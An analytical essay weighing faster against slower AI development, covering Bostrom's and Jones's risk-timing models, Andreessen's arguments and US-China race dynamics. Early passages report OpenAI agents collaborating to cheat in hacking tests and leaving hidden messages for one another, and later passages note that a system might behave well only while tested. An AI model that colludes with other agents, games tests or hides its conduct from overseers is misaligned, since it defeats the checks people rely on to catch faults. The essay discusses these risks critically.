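The AI Impacts survey asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So at least some of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more must have preferred not to slow down. They may have thought that caution wouldn't help, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

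Faster development affects safety most directly by leaving less time for testing. The Decoder reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within about three days of opening the security case in early July. A longer stop might have revealed what the agents were doing, but only if OpenAI had used the time well. More than a month had already passed since the first warnings, and the information hadn't reached the right people.

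Competition makes it harder to take that time, because a company that stops to investigate may lose its lead. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September, said that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times. Countries are also racing each other, and one expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing that race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

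Governments regulate AI more slowly than companies develop it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law entered into force in August 2024, when most of its requirements did not yet apply. Over the same period, chatbots went from a curiosity to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Slower development would give legislators, insurers and hospitals more time to respond to each model before the next one appeared, although they might not use that time well.

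Techno-optimists can reply that building sooner reveals faults sooner. This is a serious argument, and Andreessen's account of engineering as repeated building and testing depends on it. Nobody in 2020 could have studied how hundreds of AI agents collaborate to cheat. OpenAI learned about it while the damage was still small, and can now train against it. A complete halt might also make the next step more dangerous. If the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, the same budget would buy four times as much computing after a five-year pause. The first new model could then be a much bigger jump than any before it, with no intermediate models in which to notice problems first.

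Building and testing models reveals their faults, which is a good reason to keep doing it, but finding faults quickly makes people safer only if engineers can also fix them quickly. Suppose each new model has one serious fault that takes six months to understand and fix, and a company can work on only one at a time. If it builds a model every year, it fixes each fault before the next model arrives. If it builds one every three months, after two years it will have found eight faults and fixed four. It knows more than the slower company, but its four newest models each still have a serious fault, and they are also more capable of doing harm.

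More researchers, or AI that helps fix faults, could clear that backlog. If repairs sped up as much as development did, haste would add little danger, and premise 3 would be true. The Hugging Face incident suggests repairs haven't sped up that much yet. The agents had begun leaving messages for one another by 12 May, but OpenAI didn't work out what they were doing until July. The company now says its safeguards must stay ahead of what its models can do, and that it will pace their capabilities when necessary to ensure this.

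## How much risk the gains could justify

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the most detailed argument for premise 4, the claim that whatever danger haste adds is worth accepting. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with badly blocked arteries is unlikely to die on any given day, but without treatment he may have only months to live. An operation might kill him immediately or give him many healthy years. Whether he should have it, and how soon, depends on the odds, how long he has left and whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

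Everyone else is in a similar position over a longer period. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. His reply depends on his assumption that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

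Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. This is surprising because "Astronomical Waste", which he wrote in 2003, emphasized the value of future lives. He says that his calculations don't by themselves support any policy.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, he assumes they will have 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching lengthens the average life if

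(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If a successful launch adds only 20 years to people's lives, leaving them with 60, *x* must be below 1 − 40/60, or one third. The limit rises to two thirds if those 60 years are also twice as good as life today.

The 97% figure is only a first step, because it compares building AGI today with never building it, and people could also build it later. A patient who could have a safer operation next year might sensibly refuse one today, even if today's operation is better than none.

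### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom's second model includes the option of delaying the launch. In it, *p* is the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. Bostrom sets the hazard rate, a living person's chance of dying in a given year, at *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards, which gives average remaining lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years.

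Waiting one more year has three effects on a person's expected lifespan:

- The chance of a fatal launch falls by *r* × *p*, which is worth *r* × *p* × 1,400 years.
- The person lives through the extra year, which is worth one year.
- The person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and missing its benefits, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years.

People should stop waiting when the cost equals the two gains. Dividing everything by 1,400, which is the same as multiplying by *m*₁, gives

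*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁,

which rearranges to *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 10% a year. Then waiting stops being worthwhile at

*p* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19%.

If the risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.1 ≈ 9.5 years to fall to 19.4%. A starting risk of 10% is already below that level, so it is best not to wait.

Bostrom's own table agrees. It gives 9.4 years for the first case, because he takes a 10% fall over a full year, which makes *r* slightly larger (about 0.105). He doesn't list a starting risk of 10%, but his results on either side fit: an immediate launch at 5%, and a wait of eight months at 20%. Some of his other results, in years, are:

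| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 31 | 69% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3% |

(The last column comes from his formula. So does the figure of 31 years, where Bostrom prints 14.3, the same as in the neighbouring cell and apparently a slip.)

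In this model, the best launch date is furthest away when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If progress is very fast, a few years are enough. If there is no progress, waiting doesn't lower the risk, and people lose less by launching at once, even at a risk of 95%. So a pessimist about alignment research can end up recommending a quick launch.

The 1,400-year lifespan matters much less in deciding when to launch than in choosing between now and never. If a successful launch made people immortal, the wait would end at a risk of 20% instead of 19%. Having a longer life to gain makes both a failed launch and dying before the launch worse, and the two effects nearly cancel.

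The death rate matters a great deal, and Bostrom's figure is too high for this purpose. His 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but a hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% die every year. Both rates can be consistent with an average of 40 remaining years, because many people are young and most of them will die several decades from now. But over a wait of nine and a half years, about a fifth of the people in the model die, whereas the real share would be under a tenth.

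With the actual death rate, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below about 6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is roughly 18 years, after allowing for the ageing of today's population. If it starts at 10%, the best wait is three or four years instead of zero. The rule is sound, but the assumed death rate makes launching early look considerably better than it should.

### Impatience, risk aversion and safety tests

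Bostrom also tries discounting the future by 3% a year. A lifespan of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Discounting has a much larger effect when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from 14 years to 76, by which time most people now alive would be dead. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, people have more to gain from an early start, and the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years.

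People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although on average they would live just as long if they declined. Bostrom allows for this by counting each additional year for less the longer a life already is, using a typical estimate from health economics. This lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years. The adjustment is fairly mild, because the same estimate implies that, without discounting, a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a doubled lifespan, and many people surely wouldn't.

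In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. It has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. They launch sooner after passes and later after failures.

If AGI is five years away and ordinary safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause after AGI from 1.5 years to 3.0 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In other cases, good test results let developers launch sooner. If AGI already exists, for example, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

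These tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They also work only if a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a system could behave well only while developers are testing it. Such a system would pass every time, and each pass would wrongly encourage developers to launch it.

### A fast approach and a late pause

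Bostrom's advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely.

He reasons that researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months after AGI exists and 25% a year for the following year. Later progress is much slower, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Over the first 1.3 years, the risk is therefore multiplied by

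0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52.

Suppose the risk is 50% today, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Bostrom calculates that if developers could choose when to build AGI, they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it. That is 3.7 years sooner than launching after five years with no pause.

But the advice depends heavily on whether the pause happens:

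| | Pause of 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 26% | 50% |
| AGI in five years | 20% | 39% |

The percentages are the risk of killing everyone at launch. Someone who expects the pause can reasonably accept a 26% risk instead of 20% to prevent five years of deaths, but hurrying and then failing to pause gives the worst result in the table.

Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company would have fewer drawbacks than other kinds, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the leader's current advantage at "a small number of months", which is shorter than the pause his example calls for. A pause longer than that lead would need help from governments, which he warns could drive the work underground, move it into military programmes or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban.

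Companies already have strong commercial reasons to reach AGI quickly, but pausing afterwards would cost them money and perhaps let competitors overtake them. They are therefore likely to follow Bostrom's advice to move quickly whether or not they follow his advice to pause. Anyone who wants to use his argument to justify speed should first explain what would make companies pause.

He also assumes the size of the burst in safety progress. Researchers plausibly learn more from real systems than from theory, but it is less clear that they would learn enough in 16 months to halve the danger.

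### How much extinction risk wealth can justify

The gains Bostrom considers come mostly from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept for higher incomes. He starts from what Americans seem willing to pay to reduce their chance of dying, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

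The answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into a measure of well-being. A parameter called γ (gamma) sets how sharply the function bends:

- If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.
- If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one.
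- If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much.

Set present consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0. To make a year of life worth six years' consumption, well-being today has to be 6. With logarithmic utility, it is 6 + ln *c* at consumption *c*, so a tenfold rise brings it to about 8.3. Accepting a one-off risk *x* of extinction is then worthwhile if

(1 − *x*) × 8.3 > 6,

or *x* < 28%. If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*. A tenfold rise brings it only to 6.9, and the limit is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%.

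The same calculation gives limits for other gains:

| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 19% | 11% | 7.2% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

If γ is 2 or more, radical abundance hardly justifies more danger than a fourfold rise in income does. A forecast of explosive growth therefore helps the techno-optimist case much less than it seems to, unless well-being keeps rising with wealth as logarithmic utility implies. Logarithmic utility also implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. He notes that much economic research uses values of γ above 1.

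These limits come from comparing a sudden gain to no growth at all. Jones also compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. People who turn down the gamble then still get richer, so they gain less by taking it. If γ is 2, they should accept an extinction risk of at most 4.9% to raise growth to 10% a year, and at most 7.1% for immediate unlimited consumption.

In a different version of the model, people decide how many years to run a dangerous AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so each year's 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss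 then equals the gain.

With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the loss is 12% from the start, and they should never turn the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction precisely enough to tell 1% a year from 2%.

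Jones adds that poorer people should be willing to accept more danger than rich people because they gain more from each extra dollar. This holds only if poorer people would receive the extra money.

### Why longer lives change Jones's answer

Jones's limits rise sharply if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100:

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
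|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live.

A short calculation shows how little of the higher limit comes from wealth. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. Adding the death rate means that the future shrinks in value by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. A constant stream of well-being is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years in the first case and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 in the second. Even if AI made nobody richer, people should accept an extinction risk of up to

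1 − 50/67 ≈ 25%.

So if γ is 2 or 3, the case for taking large risks depends almost entirely on medicine. This agrees with Bostrom's result, although Jones uses a different method and a much smaller medical gain.

Jones acknowledges that his model omits the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to cover pauses. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, the extended model showed that a pause would be best in some cases.

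### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run.

They first suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Every society has to pass through the same dangerous stages, so a faster one spends less time in each. For example, if a stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% risk each year, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. Getting through it in 25 years halves that to about 5%. If the danger never fades, catastrophe is certain eventually, and going faster can't make it more likely.

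Stopping isn't safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would probably end in disaster.

Their second argument is that richer people should spend more on safety. With sensible policy, the yearly risk can therefore rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

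The argument is strongest for continuing dangers such as nuclear war, because each year of exposure adds to the risk. It is weaker for AGI, where much of the danger probably comes from building and releasing the first systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk" and accept that speed has no clear effect on it. Performing a dangerous experiment sooner does not change the risk if the experiment is equally dangerous at any time, but it increases the risk if researchers could have made the experiment safer by waiting.

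Their first argument also requires protective technology to speed up along with everything else. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technological growth, so speeding up the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Laws, international agreements and public understanding often develop at their own pace, so this exception may well apply to AI.

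### Future generations, families and late cures

Bostrom's rule changes most if future generations count. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who will exist only if we choose one way and not another, an individual's death is still bad, but extinction is vastly worse. The hazard rate that matters most is then the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that is 0.1% and AI would remove it, waiting stops being worthwhile at a launch risk of

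0.001/(0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%,

instead of 19%. With the launch risk falling at a rate of 10% a year, the best wait from 50% is about 39 years. From 10%, it is about 23 years.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) used the same kind of trade-off and found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder also warned that it would be rational for people who cared only about their own survival to accept much more risk. This gives the owners of an AI company, for example, a reason to launch earlier than is best for humanity.

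Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't necessarily endorse the person-affecting view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argues that governments in practice come closer to serving living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. Both points are reasonable, but governments also plan to store nuclear waste safely for many centuries, which suggests that they give future people some weight, and even a modest weight changes his results.

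Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's basic model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years before launch instead of 9.5. The risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%.

Bostrom considers love for relatives, but only for living ones. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He suggests that these wishes roughly cancel out. Some readers objected that this leaves out the wish to have descendants. A couple who hope for grandchildren would lose something if humanity ended, and people who don't exist yet have no wishes that could balance the couple's.

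Bostrom recognises that the old and the young also have different interests. With the same starting risk of 50%, falling at a rate of 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with ten years left should want a launch within about a month, at a risk of nearly 50%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years, until the risk is 14%. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since sick and elderly people have less time to wait.

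The model also assumes that the death rate falls at the moment of launch, but new treatments would need trials, factories and doctors. If they took 20 years, about 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime at today's rate. This delay hardly changes the best launch date if people don't discount the future, because the treatments would arrive 20 years after the launch whenever it happened, and survivors would still gain centuries.

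The same delay matters much more with a 3% discount rate. If the only alternative is never launching, the highest risk worth accepting for a launch now drops from 44% to 21%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, the best wait rises from about 12 years to 19.

A small chance of a very long life can justify more risk than a certain but modest extension. If superintelligence were certain to add 20 years to people's lives, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to 7%. With a one-in-ten chance of living for 1,400 years, that threshold rises to 16%, because the very long lifespans account for most of the average. Anyone who finds it odd to risk everyone's life for an unlikely cure has a reason to discount very long lives more heavily than Bostrom's basic model does.

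Bostrom counts a failed launch as equivalent to immediate death. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case a higher chance of misalignment would be tolerable. Some readers replied that such a superintelligence could also keep people alive in misery. If that misery were as bad as a good life is good, a 1% chance of 1,400 years of it would cancel out a 1% chance of 1,400 good years.

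### Killing, consent and what people actually want

Some objections would remain even with better numbers. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the share of people a launch is expected to kill. His first calculation therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain, nearly 8 billion, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Several readers thought this showed that the reasoning had gone badly wrong, since almost nobody would accept the certain deaths in exchange for those longer lives.

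Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also pointed out that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This would partly explain the reaction, since a gamble everyone shares seems fairer than a massacre that benefits the survivors.

But the later models have the same problem at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing rule favours launching once the risk reaches 32%. Averaging treats that as equivalent to killing nearly a third of humanity to lengthen everyone else's lives. The extinction risk may be worse, because survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild. Jones raises a similar caveat about his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says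 many people's instincts are more cautious.

Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't ask what people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a thousand-year life, would think the question was mad and wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to decide that they are confused and would really prefer the gamble.

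Evidence on how much people value longer lives is mixed. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of Americans said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People may value extra years more when they have few left. But a sick person who wants to stay alive isn't necessarily willing to risk everyone else's life.

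Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent. Asking for everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too much, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon who is right about the odds still can't operate on a patient who refuses. Bostrom's calculation might help a patient decide about his own operation, but it doesn't give an AI company the right to decide for eight billion people.

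A techno-optimist can answer that a ban would also decide for everyone. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk has no say in a treaty that forbids it. This is a real objection to a ban, but most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to develop a cure in time, so the people who want to launch have more to justify.

A majority vote might not be enough to justify the risk. Democracies let governments impose small risks, such as those from power stations and air traffic, on people who object, but they don't let a majority impose a one-in-five chance of death on everyone else.

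## Whether the benefits require AGI, and require it soon

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. If someone prevents the creation of an AI that could have saved people, he calls their deaths "a form of murder". This is his bluntest statement of premise 5, that delay would lose a large part of the benefits. It raises three questions: how many deaths a given delay would cause, whether preventing a rescue is killing, and whether the same reasoning would condemn people whose haste causes deaths.

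### The deaths that a year's delay would cause

About 62 million people die every year. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI would eventually prevent 10% of those deaths. If building it a year later also makes every treatment a year late, the expected cost of the delay is

62 million × 0.10 × 0.5 = 3.1 million lives.

The delay moves the whole process back and so loses one year of the eventual benefit, however slowly the treatments spread. Three million people is about five times the number malaria kills each year, so Andreessen is right to take delay seriously.

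The 10% and the even chance are invented, and nobody knows the true figures. If AGI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the loss falls to 310,000 lives.

The same year might also make AGI safer. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a delay that costs 3.1 million lives breaks even if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by

3.1 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

Even if AGI were certain to prevent every death, a year's delay would break even at about 0.8 percentage points.

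### Killing and preventing a rescue

Most people think that failing to save someone is less bad than killing them. A man who buys a new car instead of donating mosquito nets hasn't murdered anyone. But Andreessen is accusing people of stopping others from helping, which is more serious than failing to help. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is much worse than staying on the beach as a bystander, and a government that bans AGI looks more like the person holding back the lifeguard.

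That comparison assumes the lifeguard would endanger nobody else. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain, without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, very few of them American. The same demand for evidence has delayed useful drugs, and some patients have died waiting for them. But Kelsey would not have been a murderer even if thalidomide had proved harmless, because she had a good reason to ask and no wish for anyone to die. People who want to delay AGI because they think it might kill everyone may be mistaken, but they are in much the same position.

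Andreessen could drop the word "murder" and keep most of his point, because a needless rule that led to three million deaths would be one of the worst policies in history. But he would still have to show that the rule was needless.

### Deaths caused by haste

Pixel Envy objects that Andreessen doesn't apply his principle to deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If preventing a rescue is murder, recklessly releasing a machine that kills people must be at least as bad. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point causes 82 million deaths in expectation, about 26 times as many as the year's delay in the example. Someone who cares only about outcomes will count deaths from delay and deaths from haste equally, and someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will count deaths from haste more heavily.

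Rushing development can also delay its benefits. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists them among Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on the service the following year, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept expanding.

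A self-driving car also isn't AGI. When the manifesto appeared, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Some proposals, including MIRI's treaty, would now affect both, but most critics want to slow general systems. The harm from slowing them depends on how many of the benefits require them.

### What narrower AI could deliver

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can have most of the benefits without AGI. He distinguishes three properties: high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to act for long periods without supervision). He thinks AI systems with one or two of these can be powerful tools that people still control, and that the danger comes mainly from combining all three. He would therefore make developers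 who combine them strictly liable for harm, and cap training at about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

AlphaFold is the standard example of a highly intelligent system with neither generality nor autonomy. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, and has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It can't write an email or break into a computer. But few problems in medicine come with so much clean data and such a clear test of success. No one has a comparable collection showing, for example, how thousands of drugs affect the whole human body over ten years.

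The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes building AI that is general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would propose theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A chemist might ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, then decide for herself whether to test it. The system could also estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, so that a safety program could block it.

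Bengio's proposed system would cover far more of medicine than AlphaFold does, but it was only a research plan. It would also be easy to misuse. A programmer could automate a loop of asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The combined program would be an agent, so the proposal needs rules about how people use the system as well as a good design.

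Techno-optimists can reply that general systems already do scientific work that specialised ones don't. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anthropic's general models have also matched experts at many protein-design tasks, without anyone building a separate program for each task.

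That is good evidence that generality helps science, but weaker evidence that science needs autonomy, since people could check the system's work at each step. Checking would be slower, and companies would have to give up some of the agents they already sell, so Aguirre's proposal would be more expensive now than when he made it. But it would still make delaying AGI much less harmful. If narrower or supervised systems could save 60% of the people in the example, a year's delay would lead to about 1.2 million deaths instead of 3.1 million.

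Bostrom points out that a medical breakthrough without AGI would also make waiting safer. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about as much risk of dying as

5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5

years of waiting does today. He considers this more plausible if AGI is still decades away. But it gives people who fear dying before AGI arrives a good reason to fund research on ageing now.

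### Andreessen's argument about China

Andreessen ends his June 2023 essay for a16z with the risk that frightens him most. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI purely as a way to control its population, and intends to spread that system through its 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. On this view, an American slowdown would lead to Chinese AI rather than safer AI. He recommends competing as hard as possible to win, which he regards as Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy.

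He is right to worry about authoritarian uses of AI. The Chinese authorities have used cameras and software to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang on an enormous scale. But he exaggerates when he says China wants AI for nothing else. For example, Hugging Face used a Chinese company's open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents.

Reagan's record also supports a more careful policy. While spending heavily on weapons, he negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles and let each country send inspectors to the other. Unlike a nuclear missile, a misaligned AGI could act without human orders and harm the country that built it, so winning this race would not necessarily make the winner safe.

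Andreessen claims that only totalitarian oppression could stop AI from spreading. That may be true of models that are already public, but it is much less true of new leading models, because training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

The American government already controls those chips. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 America began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in America are exempt. The controls are imperfect, and the government faces a scandal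 over chips that allegedly reached China anyway, but enforcement hasn't required a police state. Andreessen's objection gets stronger the longer a restriction lasts, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would let smaller groups train dangerous models.

### How much time America's lead could buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Following closely lets them train on the answers of American models and copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding just behind the leader, and who loses some of that help if the leader slows down.

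Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by 6.5 months of progress at today's speed. If American companies slow to half speed and Chinese companies don't slow at all, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 13 months. If Chinese companies slow to three-quarters of their present speed, it lasts 26 months. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety tests before release might even widen it. These estimates are rough, and the theft of one leading model could erase the lead immediately.

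A lead of this size allows America to slow down or pause briefly, but not to halt alone for decades. Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt by America alone than against what Amodei proposes.

### A real race and a self-made one

Even some critics of the race accept that it is partly real. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. According to AsiaOne, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If AI becomes as good at hacking as Amodei expects, even a short Chinese lead could cause a lot of damage.

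But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He adds that if America were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, China might steal or sabotage the technology, so trying to secure such an advantage could itself be dangerous.

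It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who said they would be more comfortable slowing down once America was further ahead, but none of them could clearly say how far. People who fear AI can fairly ask Andreessen how he would know that the lead was large enough, since he asks them how they would know that danger was near. Fears of falling behind have misled Americans before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful.

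Much of the pressure also comes from inside America. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company's nearest rival is therefore probably another American company. A federal law could slow them all equally without China's cooperation.

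### What China has agreed to

China called Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Its suspicion is understandable, because it has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place. In his September essay, Amodei also asked democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and in November he backed three bills to tighten export controls.

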